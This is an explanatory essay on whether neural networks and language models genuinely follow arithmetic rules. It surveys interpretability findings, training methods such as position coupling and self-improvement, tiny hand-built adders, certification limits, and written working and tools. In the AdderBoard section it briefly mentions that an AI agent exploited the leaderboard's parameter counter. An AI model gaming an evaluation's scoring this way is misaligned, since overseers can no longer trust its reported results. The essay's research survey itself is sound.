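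Whether "the rule" guides the rotation network depends on what the rule is. If the rule is "add the numbers, then subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more", the network's outputs fit the rule but aren't guided by it, because the network never makes that comparison. If the rule is the function itself, rotation is one way of following it. Quine would have denied that either rule guides the network, since he held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. By that standard, rules of grammar don't guide most native speakers either. Budding's account of tacit knowledge is more useful here, because it requires a causal structure but not the ability to describe it.

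Strong equivalence is harder to test in networks than in people. Psychologists time people's answers, and people usually take longer over sums with carries. A transformer uses the same number of layers for every single-step answer, so researchers cannot infer its steps from timing and have to rely on errors and interventions. Strong equivalence is also a poor measure of understanding on its own. A pupil who adds 36 and 59 by working out 60 + 36 and subtracting 1 does not use column addition, but few teachers would conclude that the pupil does not understand addition.

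### Fixed understanding and learning on the spot

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the rotation network understands something. They start from the idea that understanding means seeing how things are connected. A model has what they call principled understanding when it stops relying on separate memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that produces them all. On this view, the rotation network gained understanding when its circuit replaced the sums it had memorised.

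They argue that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers place on understanding. It connects many facts through one principle, relies on truths of geometry, and allows correct conclusions about new cases. It is also simpler than a stored table.

But a pocket calculator also has a compact procedure that gives correct answers across its range, and few people would say that it understands addition. One could answer that the network found its procedure, while an engineer supplied the calculator's. But then a copy of the network made by typing in the same weights by hand would not understand addition, although it would work identically. Anyone who finds this odd must either credit the calculator with a little understanding or require more than a compact circuit.

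Hu and colleagues trained five small networks on modular addition, leaving a square of the addition table out of the training data. A network that had discovered the principle behind the whole table should have filled in the square, but all five made errors there. This suggests that good results on randomly chosen sums are not enough to establish principled understanding, and Beckmann and Queloz are right to rely on the circuit as well.

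They call the network's understanding crystallized because it stops changing when training ends. Fluid understanding would mean working out a new principle on the spot. They illustrate this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They report that language models had more trouble with these puzzles than people did, but such comparisons quickly become outdated.

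The distinction is useful for arithmetic. A person who has just read the definition of quus can work out that 60 quus 3 is 5. The rotation network cannot take the definition as input, since its only symbols are 113 numbers and an equals sign. A language model can, and GPT-3.5 did better at base-9 addition when Hu and colleagues put the rules in its prompt. Tests that replace the digits with new symbols also measure the ability to apply a stated rule, though they measure careful copying too.

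Beckmann and Queloz are more cautious about large language models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel. They cite studies of logical inference in which a model had a circuit that correctly handled an argument's form, but circuits that responded to its content sometimes overrode it. The model was less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about fruit. Shallower circuits could similarly override a sound circuit for addition, so finding the sound one would not show that the model can be trusted.

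### Explaining without executing

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that language models can explain rules they cannot carry out. When Zhang asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. The correct result is −0.79, exactly 1 lower, and forgetting a borrow would produce this error. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, the same model explained the method correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o also got the comparison wrong but explained the method well.

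By Zhang's definition, a model comprehends a procedure if it explains it flawlessly, just as people judge one another's understanding by their explanations. It is competent if it carries the procedure out reliably. Zhang attributes the gap between comprehension and competence to three features of language models. A number's vector mixes its mathematical meaning with its other uses in text, MLP layers can only approximate exact operations, and models learn to predict explanations and calculations as separate patterns. Zhang therefore expects the gap to persist in larger models unless their architecture changes.

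Zhang's claim about MLP layers is too strong for numbers of limited length. A network only has to give the right token the highest score, so an approximation with a large enough margin always produces the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition gets every entry in its addition table right this way. Zhang's argument is stronger for numbers of unlimited length.

The decimal example is also weaker evidence than it seems. While explaining the method, Claude used the same numbers and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. It could therefore carry out the procedure in writing, but failed to do so when asked the question directly. GPT-4o defended its answer by mentioning software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, so at least part of the problem may be choosing which rule applies.

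The claim that models learn explanations and calculations separately has better support. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude described carrying a 1 when it had added in another way, and Hu and colleagues found that giving GPT-3.5 the school rules made it worse at ordinary addition. But when Hu and colleagues trained models to quote each line of a program as they used it, the models became much more accurate on long numbers. An explanation can guide a calculation if the model writes it down and works from it. Zhang regards such written steps as a way to work around the limitation without removing it, though people also use pencil and paper to work around their own limitations.

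Stating a rule and applying it are separate abilities in people too. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts an argument's premises, and even accepts that the conclusion follows from them, but still refuses to draw the conclusion. No further statement can make it do so. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares this to correcting a model that agrees with each point and then repeats its mistake. Conversely, most people use grammar correctly but can't state its rules. Whether someone can explain a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether they can use it.

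### How people do arithmetic

People do not follow a single procedure either. Robert Siegler, a developmental psychologist, asked young children how they had solved each addition problem. The same child would remember some answers, count up from the larger number for others, and break others into easier sums. Adults remember most single-digit sums but sometimes count or break a sum into parts.

Siegler's work also shows that averages can mislead. Taken together, the children's solution times fitted a theory that they always counted up from the larger number, but the children reported doing so on fewer than half of the problems. When Siegler checked these reports against the times, the theory predicted the times well for problems where children said they had counted and poorly where they said they had not. Claude's account of carrying failed a similar check.

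In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many of children's errors in written arithmetic come from following a faulty procedure consistently. One common fault in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever number it belongs to. For 143 − 28, this gives 125 instead of 115. One child in their study never reset the carry in addition. For 328 + 917, the child carried a 1 from the units, added it to the tens and then added it again to the hundreds, which gave 1345 instead of 1245. Later researchers found that such faults are often unstable and that some children switch between them.

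A child who never resets the carry gets fewer sums right than Llama but is guided by a clearer procedure. Most teachers would still say the child is trying to add, not correctly computing another function, partly because the child will usually accept a correction. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes the correction right, but for everyday purposes, a person's willingness to correct an answer in light of a rule is good evidence that they are trying to follow it.

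No person meets all five criteria. Everyone makes mistakes in long sums, many adults can carry digits but can't explain why the method works, and quick mental arithmetic mixes memory with estimates. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* notes that a nine-year-old can pass a multiplication test by getting four-digit numbers right. In the results it cites, OpenAI's o1-mini multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% of products of six-digit and eight-digit numbers right, on a test nobody would give a child. Teachers forgive slips because a child's written working shows the method, whereas a model's written working is more output and may not reflect how it reached the answer.

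Using heuristics therefore does not by itself show that a network fails to understand a rule. According to Beckmann and Queloz, people differ from networks in that they can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that cover many cases. Someone who guesses that 36 + 59 is 105 can add the numbers in columns and correct the guess. Neither a network that answers in a single step nor a person who must answer immediately can do this, so it is fairer to compare a person with a pencil to a model that can write out its working. In that comparison, people's advantage is a matter of degree, and tests of older models do not show how large it is now.

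### When several explanations fit one network

To say that a procedure guides a network, researchers need evidence that favours it over others. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* how much this evidence depends on the cases they examine. They asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model could convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately and combine the results.

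The researchers tested how well each account predicted the strength of a model's preference. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the true difference between the quantities explained 69% of the variation over all examples, while two simple cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82%. The gap was much wider when the two lengths were close. The true difference then explained only 2% of the variation, and the two cues explained 76%. Representing both lengths on a common scale did hardly better than the true difference. When the researchers changed the model's internal activity, changes based on the separate cues shifted its answers more effectively.

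This is good evidence that conversion isn't the whole explanation. But Sasaki and colleagues conclude only that the separate cues fit best among the candidates they tested. A procedure nobody has proposed might fit equally well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions such as "one or the other, but not both", so that they could search through all the candidate explanations. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed tests in which the researchers altered a network's internal activity. Larger networks may be less ambiguous, but they are too large to search completely. The researchers suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and allows people to control it.

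The evidence about Claude's addition also has more than one possible interpretation. Anthropic's researchers found features for a rough estimate of the sum, for its last digit, and for a sum ending in 95. Beckmann and Queloz point out that working out the last digit and then the last two digits resembles the way people carry. However, Claude could also reach 95 by combining the last digit with the estimate, without representing a carry. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to test for a carry while keeping the estimate and the last digit the same.

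Each intervention on a network rules out some procedures it might be using, just as each new sum rules out some functions it might be computing. Researchers can run only finitely many experiments, so Kripke's sceptic could always invent another procedure that fits all the results. But interventions can distinguish between procedures that give the same answer to every sum, which no list of answers can do.

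## Can training or architecture make a network's own arithmetic reliable?

Column addition is awkward for a language model, which writes the leading digit first and receives both numbers as one long string. Most attempts to improve a network's own arithmetic change how the numbers are written or how the network keeps track of positions. Many of these attempts aim for length generalisation, which means correct answers on numbers longer than any in training. That is a more ambitious goal than multiplying numbers of one fixed length, which networks did better with spaces between digits or an extra training target for the running sum.

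### Units first, with written working

In 2023, Nayoung Lee and other researchers trained small transformers to write answers backwards, so that 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 49 = 207. According to *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), this raised accuracy and reduced the number of examples the networks needed. A network that starts with the units can work out each carry from the digit it has just written.

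Written working removes a different obstacle by splitting a calculation into steps small enough for a single pass through the layers. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, compared these changes in small transformers that multiply two five-digit numbers or do long division. For 57257 × 51422, the working lists 57257 × 5, 57257 × 1 and so on, and the final line gives the whole product. The basic network had one layer. The percentages of correct answers were:

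| Change | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Answer reversed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Written working | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| More layers | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Answer reversed, written working | 99.6% | not tested |
| Answer reversed, more layers | 99.9% | 30.1% |
| Written working, more layers | 99.3% | 100% |

Reversing the digits did not improve multiplication by itself, but it removed nearly all the remaining errors once the network also wrote out its working. It made division worse, because long division starts with the leading digits. No single order is therefore best for a model that has to do every operation.

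The deeper network's 99.9% accuracy in the table, with reversed answers and no working, is hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' finding that a 12-layer network got about 1% of four-digit products right after similar training. Qiu and colleagues describe their deeper network only as "multi-layer" and do not discuss the difference. They also tested only numbers of the length used in training, so the table shows that a network can learn these steps but not that it can repeat them for longer numbers.

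### A school curriculum for a tiny model

In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on the operations in the order a school would teach them. The model trained first on English text, then on addition and subtraction, the times table, longer multiplications and finally long division, with written working throughout.

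The clearest gain was in division. In an earlier format, the model had to guess large multiples of the divisor, and it got only 4% of a small test set right even with staged lessons. Kasliwal replaced this format with long division as taught in school. For 3024 ÷ 6, the model divides 30 by 6, brings down the 2, divides again, brings down the 4, and divides once more to reach 504. With this method, it got 86.7% of 300 new problems with single-digit divisors right. Staged lessons were clearly not enough without a better method, but Kasliwal did not test the better method without them.

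The model soon lost this skill. When the training file ran out, training started again from the addition and subtraction stage, and after 20,000 more steps the model got none of the 300 divisions right. Over the same period, its accuracy on sums of up to three digits rose from 93.4% to 99.2%. Kasliwal suggests mixing old problems into every later stage but did not test this.

The model got 0 out of 486 four-digit sums right. In its working, it splits 482 + 357 into 400 + 300 + 80 + 50 + 2 + 7, so it had never had to split off the thousands. Tokenization may also have contributed, because the vocabulary has single tokens for many two- and three-digit numbers but splits four-digit numbers irregularly.

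Multiplication never got above about 11%. For 983 × 43, the model correctly worked out all six partial products and then wrote:

36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 43992

The correct total is 42269. Written working is only as reliable as its hardest step, and this format required the model to add six numbers at once, starting with the leading digit, although it had only learned to add two numbers reliably. Kasliwal proposes adding them two at a time: 36000 + 2700 = 38700, then 38700 + 3200 = 41900, and so on. Writing the total in reverse, with the units digit first, might also help. Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network combined five partial products in its final line almost perfectly when it wrote that line in this order.

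### Lining up the columns

A transformer needs a signal for each token's position. Without one, a one-layer network could not distinguish 12 + 34 from 21 + 43, because the two contain the same tokens. The usual signal encodes each token's position in the whole text, which gives little information about which column a digit is in. The units digits are the third and sixth tokens in 653 + 49, but the third and eighth in 653 + 1049. A network can learn which positions to pair for the lengths in its training data, but in longer numbers the matching digits are at new positions and different distances from each other.

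Cho and colleagues solve this by giving the same position number to all digits of the same value, a method they call position coupling. They also add zeros so that both numbers have the same length, and reverse the answer. For 653 + 49 = 702, leaving out the markers at each end, the two ways of numbering the tokens are:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
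| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

All the units digits now have position 8, all the tens 7 and all the hundreds 6. The numbering starts from a random value in each training example, here 6, so that the network learns to use high position numbers even though its training sums are short.

Suppose the network has written 2 and 0 and needs the hundreds digit. One attention head can collect the input digits at position 6, which are 6 and 0 and add up to 6. Another can collect the three digits at position 7, which are the inputs 5 and 4 and the 0 just written. Since 5 + 4 is 9 but the written digit is 0, the tens column must have received a carry, so it also carries 1 into the hundreds column. The hundreds digit is therefore 6 + 1 = 7. The same two steps work for every column.

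Cho and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and two heads can add very long numbers in this way. If d is the length of its vectors, and d is at least 21, the numbers can have up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Vectors of only 37 numbers are enough for 1,022 digits. They then looked at a network of this shape that had learned from examples and found attention patterns strikingly similar to those they had designed by hand. Attention patterns show where a network gets its information, not how it combines it, but this is still better evidence of a column procedure than accuracy alone.

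The measured gains were large. One-layer networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits passed 95% accuracy on 70-digit sums. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was correct. Networks trained on up to 20 digits reached the same accuracy on 135-digit sums, and those trained on up to 30 reached it on 200-digit sums, the longest tested in this experiment. An older method, which puts a matching letter in front of each digit, worked only up to about 50 digits after the same training. These figures are medians over several runs. From each run, the researchers reported the version of the network that did best on separate 200-digit sums, so the selection favored versions that handled long sums well.

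In this format, networks with one to five layers did about equally well, and those with six did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks have more capacity to learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their "Abacus embeddings" number the digits from the start of each number, which is written units first, so the units get 1, the tens 2 and so on, without any added zeros. During training, the count starts from a random value between 1 and 100.

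After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, standard transformers with these embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on longer numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when the researchers also fed the original input into the later layers and ran the same block of layers more than once, which suits a procedure that repeats one step.

The networks could handle sums of about 120 digits, which is close to a limit set by the training method. In training, the numbering of digit positions started at 100 at most and answers had at most 21 digits, so the highest position was 120 and the network never learned what position 121 means. McLeish and colleagues point out that training with a wider range of starting values would raise the limit. Column addition has no such limit, because a pupil who has learned it can apply it to the 121st column without practicing on that column.

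Lining up digits helped less with other tasks. McLeish and colleagues' networks multiplied almost perfectly within their training range of 15 digits but did poorly on longer numbers. Networks trained to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits correctly sorted at most 4.5% of harder lists, which had up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. Position coupling worked well for multiplication when one of the two numbers always had two digits and the network had at least two layers.

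These results suggest that much of the difficulty with long sums is finding the right digits to add, rather than adding them. The researchers also supplied much of the rule themselves, since the networks were given the step of lining up units under units, which a pupil has to learn. Cho and colleagues say their method is meant for tasks whose structure people already know.

### Changing how numbers are represented

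Another approach is to change the vectors that represent numbers. Language models already learn to place numbers on circles, using Fourier features. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in 2025 researchers helped models learn arithmetic better by building in such features from the start.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects whether it learns circles. If each token holds three digits, the last token of the answer to 1,700 + 2,600 must be 300, the remainder when 700 + 600 is divided by 1,000. This is modular addition, which favours circles, and training on such sums reliably produces them, according to *Convergent Evolution*. When the whole answer fits in a single token, several strategies work, and what the network learns depends on the optimiser, the method that updates its weights.

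*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) proposes BitTokens, which represent each number as one token that encodes its binary digits (36, for example, is 100100). This avoids splitting numbers across several tokens and is meant to save models from writing long working for simple calculations. The researchers tested it only on small language models and did not work out how a commercial model would recognise every number in ordinary text or decide how precisely to state a result.

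### Training on a model's own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, changed the training data rather than the network's design. A network trained on sums up to a certain length can often solve sums one digit longer, and their method relies on this.

The researchers first trained a six-layer transformer on two million correct sums of 1 to 16 digits, with the digits of both the numbers and the answers reversed. The network then answered 50,000 sums of 17 digits, and the researchers added those answers to its training data without checking them. After brief further training, the network answered 18-digit sums, and the process repeated with longer sums. The network stayed almost perfectly accurate up to 100 digits, without special position signals or any more correct answers supplied by people.

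By the time the network reached 100-digit sums, it had trained on its own answers to sums almost as long. At each stage it had to generalise by only one digit, rather than go straight from 16 digits to 100.

This method risks training the network on its own mistakes. If the network got 1% of the 17-digit sums wrong, 500 of the 50,000 new examples would be wrong, and a network trained on them would produce the next round of answers. Errors in addition stayed rare enough not to matter, but errors in multiplication and in finding paths through mazes built up until the method failed.

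Lee and colleagues prevented this with two filters, one that removes answers based on their length and one that keeps only answers that win a majority vote. With these filters, the method again worked far beyond the original training range. Neither filter checks the arithmetic, so a mistake could still get through if most of the competing answers share it.

### Building the arithmetic in

A designer can also build exact arithmetic into a network. In 2018, Andrew Trask and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the neural arithmetic logic unit, which includes a layer whose weights tend towards −1, 0 or 1 during training. When the weights reach these values, the layer adds or subtracts its inputs, whatever their size. But its inputs must be quantities, so a language model would have to convert the tokens "36" and "59" into quantities, select the operation and convert the result back into text. Similarly,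 a calculator embedded in the model does exact arithmetic, but the model can still send it the wrong numbers or operation.

Setting a transformer's weights by hand avoids this, because the network works with ordinary digits throughout. Doing so became a competition in 2026. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos had asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Their networks had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters (adjustable weights). He then invited others to build smaller ones and published a leaderboard called AdderBoard. The rules require a genuine transformer that writes one digit at a time, and forbid surrounding code that helps with the addition.

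By April 2026, the smallest hand-built network on the leaderboard had 10 parameters. In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* that an AI agent had designed one with 5 parameters in eight minutes. This network added all 10,010 of the leaderboard's test pairs correctly.

Such small parameter counts are possible because much of the procedure is built into the design, which does not count as parameters under the rules. When two 10-digit numbers are separated by a plus sign, matching digits are always 11 tokens apart. The five-parameter network uses a fixed position signal that repeats every 11 tokens, so matching digits get the same signal, and this signal counts as zero parameters. With 11-digit numbers, matching digits would be 12 tokens apart and the signal would no longer line them up. Liu (2026) admits in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that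 an earlier small design may also be overfitted to adding digits.

Networks that learn their weights from examples need more parameters. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained a one-layer network with 57 parameters that also got all 10,010 test pairs right. The network places the ten digits at equal distances along an arc of a circle and uses two MLP neurons to detect carries, and training failed when it had only one.

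Zarechnev calls the difference in size between the smallest hand-built and smallest trained networks the "discoverability gap". In March, the trained network was about one and a half times as large as the hand-built networks it was compared with, which had 36 to 40 parameters. It is more than 11 times as large as the five-parameter network. That ratio depends heavily on the rules for counting parameters, and Ganesan's agents later exploited the parameter counter in another attempt. But the smallest hand-built networks are clearly smaller than the smallest trained ones, and Papailiopoulos also explains this by saying that a hand-built network can use weights that training would be unlikely to find.

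The trained network also depends a good deal on its designer's choices. Zarechnev started with a 242-parameter network and shrank it in 12 steps, often by building patterns found in the trained weights into the next design. Zarechnev also chose the training examples carefully, making sums with many carries much more common at first and then gradually reducing their share. About one training run in ten succeeded when there were fewer of these sums, but all three runs succeeded when there were more and their share fell on a fixed schedule. Three runs are too few for a precise success rate, but the result agrees with Quirke and colleagues' finding that extra carry chains helped two-layer networks.

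A transformer's design allows it to add exactly. A handful of well-chosen weights is enough for ten-digit numbers, and one layer is enough for much longer numbers if the columns are already lined up. Finding such weights through training is harder, and so far people have managed it mostly by building in part of the answer.

### Does success on longer numbers show that a network learned the rule?

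Testing a network on numbers longer than those it trained on is much more demanding than testing it on unseen numbers of familiar length. A network that gets 95% of 200-digit sums completely right makes a mistake in only about one column in 4,000, if its errors are independent. Neither stored answers nor a rough estimate of the carry would be that accurate. Networks with lined-up digits and reversed answers have probably learned to add two digits and a carry, and to repeat this for each digit they write. They come closer to column addition than any of the networks that work out the answer before writing it.

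A very accurate procedure can still have exceptions, though. If a network gets 10,000 random sums right, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so an error rate that high would mean about 30 million billion wrong answers.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, looked for such hidden exceptions. They trained transformers to recognise whether a proposed binary sum is correct. The training was unusually thorough, because it also gave the networks the correct carries and intermediate sums. The researchers kept 150 networks for each length, all of which had passed strict checks without a single error. They then tested them on every pair of numbers they had held back:

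| Length of the numbers | Networks with errors | Median errors in those networks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

The 10-bit test had about 3.1 million examples, and a typical faulty network got fewer than two in a million wrong. The ten faulty networks all failed on different examples, so a tester who knew where the errors were would need ten examples to expose them all. Picking examples at random, the tester would need about three million, or 96% of the test, to have a 95% chance of catching all ten networks.

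Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also proved that adding one gate to any circuit of a certain common type can make errors much harder to find by testing. For addition, the extra gate can recognise a particular value of the first number and make the circuit accept every proposed sum, including wrong ones, whenever that value appears. There is one such faulty circuit for each possible value, and each test example can rule out only one of them, so a tester would need at least 2⁶⁴ examples for 64-bit numbers. The same holds for transformers with one extra attention head and slightly longer vectors.

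These faulty circuits resemble Kripke's quus, since they match addition everywhere except in a region nobody has tested. The proof shows only that they exist, not that training tends to produce them. The errors in the trained networks are more relevant in practice, and they were rarer and less systematic. A high score on long numbers is good evidence that a network has learned a general procedure, but it doesn't rule out exceptions. Ruling them out would require examining the weights, which is much easier in a network with five parameters than in one with billions.

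### Do the gains carry over to general-purpose models?

Most of these results come from small networks that do only arithmetic. McLeish and colleagues showed that their embeddings work with the position signals that language models use, but they tested this only on arithmetic and say that larger experiments with ordinary text are needed. Digits are also harder to number in ordinary text, because digits in the same place in a date, a price list or a software version do not always belong in the same column, and people do not write numbers backwards. Lee and colleagues raise a similar doubt about special position signals and formats.

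Changes to the training data should be easier to transfer to other models because they don't alter the architecture. Lee and colleagues also tried their method on Meta's one- and three-billion-parameter Llama models, and report that models already trained on text improved faster and reached harder problems than those starting from random weights. Rule-following fine-tuning also worked on GPT-3.5. But in both cases the gains were on the tasks used in training, and better arithmetic in one format does not guarantee better arithmetic in another.

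Arithmetic training can also compete with other training. In Kasliwal's experiments, a model needed some training on English text before it could learn to write its working, but extending that training from 20,000 to 50,000 steps cut its later arithmetic score from 33% to 19%. These were single runs of a tiny model, and a large one has much more capacity for both. The loss of division after a return to addition still suggests a risk for general-purpose models, because they keep learning new tasks long after their arithmetic training ends.

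## Does reliable mathematics need a network that follows the rules inside?

To multiply two nine-digit numbers, most people would write down intermediate results or use a calculator rather than work in their heads, and they would check the answer if it was important. Language models can do the same, so their mathematics might be reliable even if their single-step arithmetic is not.

### Unaided arithmetic in 2026

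There are few recent measurements of what leading models can do without these aids. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) observes that reliance on tools increasingly overshadows research on models' own arithmetic.

Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested three families of models on Number Cookbook, a benchmark of elementary tasks such as adding, comparing and rounding numbers. The models gave these percentages of exactly correct answers:

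| Model | Usual lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

On the high setting, Gemini wrote about 6,000 tokens of reasoning per question, which helped a great deal with longer numbers but made it slightly worse at shorter ones. The minimal setting is not a clean test of single-step answers, because Gemini's replies averaged 169 tokens, far more than a number needs, and probably contained some working. Newer models in all three families may do much better.

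*LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), uses seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 up to a product of two nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven right five times in a row. In May 2025, no model had passed the nine-digit problem, but the answer key was wrong that year. The correct product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, is too large for JavaScript's ordinary numbers to hold exactly, so a model that gave the right answer would have failed. The test also allows written working, so it does not measure what these models can do in a single step.

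Small models still get many multiplications wrong. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them on nearly 17,000 multiplications and limited each answer to ten tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps. The best model got 60.8% right. Another, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A model that represents odd and even on a separate circle might make such errors, but Bolton and colleagues did not examine Qwen's internal workings, and the Llama and Gemma models they tested showed no such pattern. Wen and colleagues' formula for carry errors in addition did not fit Qwen's multiplication errors.

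### Many short steps instead of one long one

A network that writes out its working gets another pass through its layers for every token. It can therefore add two 100-digit numbers one column at a time, reading two digits and the last carry, then writing an answer digit and a new carry. Each column needs only a short computation because the previous carry is already written down, so no pass has to follow a carry through a long row of nines.

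Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how much written working helps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of many common words, then asked them to add up the numbers for a series of words. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could not reliably add up more than six. With it, the longest series that models totalled correctly at least 80% of the time was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5.

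But each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is

pⁿ

With 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 99.99%, it is about 90%. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success s:

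n ≈ ln s / ln p

By this formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. That rises to 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%, so small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer calculations. By the same formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption can fail. They had models keep a running total, adding one number per turn and writing only the new total. Most models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

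To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones, some of them wrong. The more errors these contained, the more often a model made a new one at turn 100, even though the researchers checked only whether it had updated the previous total correctly. Very large models were nearly perfect after a correct history but not after a faulty one. A language model learns to continue text in a way that resembles what came before, so a history full of mistakes may make another mistake more likely. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

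In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026), 15 open models received two numbers and a complete list of operations to perform, such as S₃ = S₁ + S₂ and then S₄ = S₃ − S₂. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. It still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100, so the enormous numbers that some multiplications produced do not fully explain the decline.

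Ten of the models usually showed their steps. In the longest procedures, they completed an average of 28% of the steps before their first mistake. Calculation errors were the most common first mistake, but as the procedures grew longer, the models more often used the wrong earlier value or skipped a step. In seven of the ten, 12–20% of answers were right despite a wrong step, so the written steps may not always have produced the answer.

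### Voting on each step

If a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, repeating each step several times and taking the majority answer can correct them. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of error, independently of the others. At least two of three attempts will then be wrong only 0.03% of the time. Over 196 steps, taking the majority answer from three attempts raises the chance of getting every step right from 14% to 94%.

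Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tried this on MD5, a calculation of that length that turns text into a code. Changing one character of the text scrambles the whole code, so a model can't estimate the answer or guess it from similar examples. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b selected each operation and passed four large numbers from step to step. Other copies performed the operations, with a vote among three attempts at each one. Together they computed correct codes with no ordinary program doing any of the arithmetic.

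*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied the same idea on a much larger scale to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves, so even 99.9999% accuracy per move would give only a 35% chance of finishing without an error. The researchers used separate model calls for each move, chose the move by vote and discarded replies that showed signs of being unreliable.

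This method depends on dividing the task. Sinha and colleagues found that voting hardly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single reply, and *LEAD* (2026) concludes that long calculations are stable only when researchers split them up. Voting also cannot correct mistakes that the attempts share. If a model consistently misreads a symbol, all three attempts may give the same wrong answer.

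### Handing the arithmetic to a program

A calculator removes errors in the arithmetic itself. The model writes an expression such as 983 * 43, and a program computes it and adds the result, 42269, to the text the model reads next. The network no longer needs a dependable procedure for multiplication, but it still has to choose the operation and the numbers. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and a model tries to find the original price by multiplying 80 by 1.2. The calculator correctly returns 96, but the original price was £100.

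The model also has to use the program and report its result correctly. In Bie and colleagues' test of long additions, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually wrote a short Python program. Its few remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the answer. Programs can also give inexact results, as the rounded product in sanand0's answer key shows.

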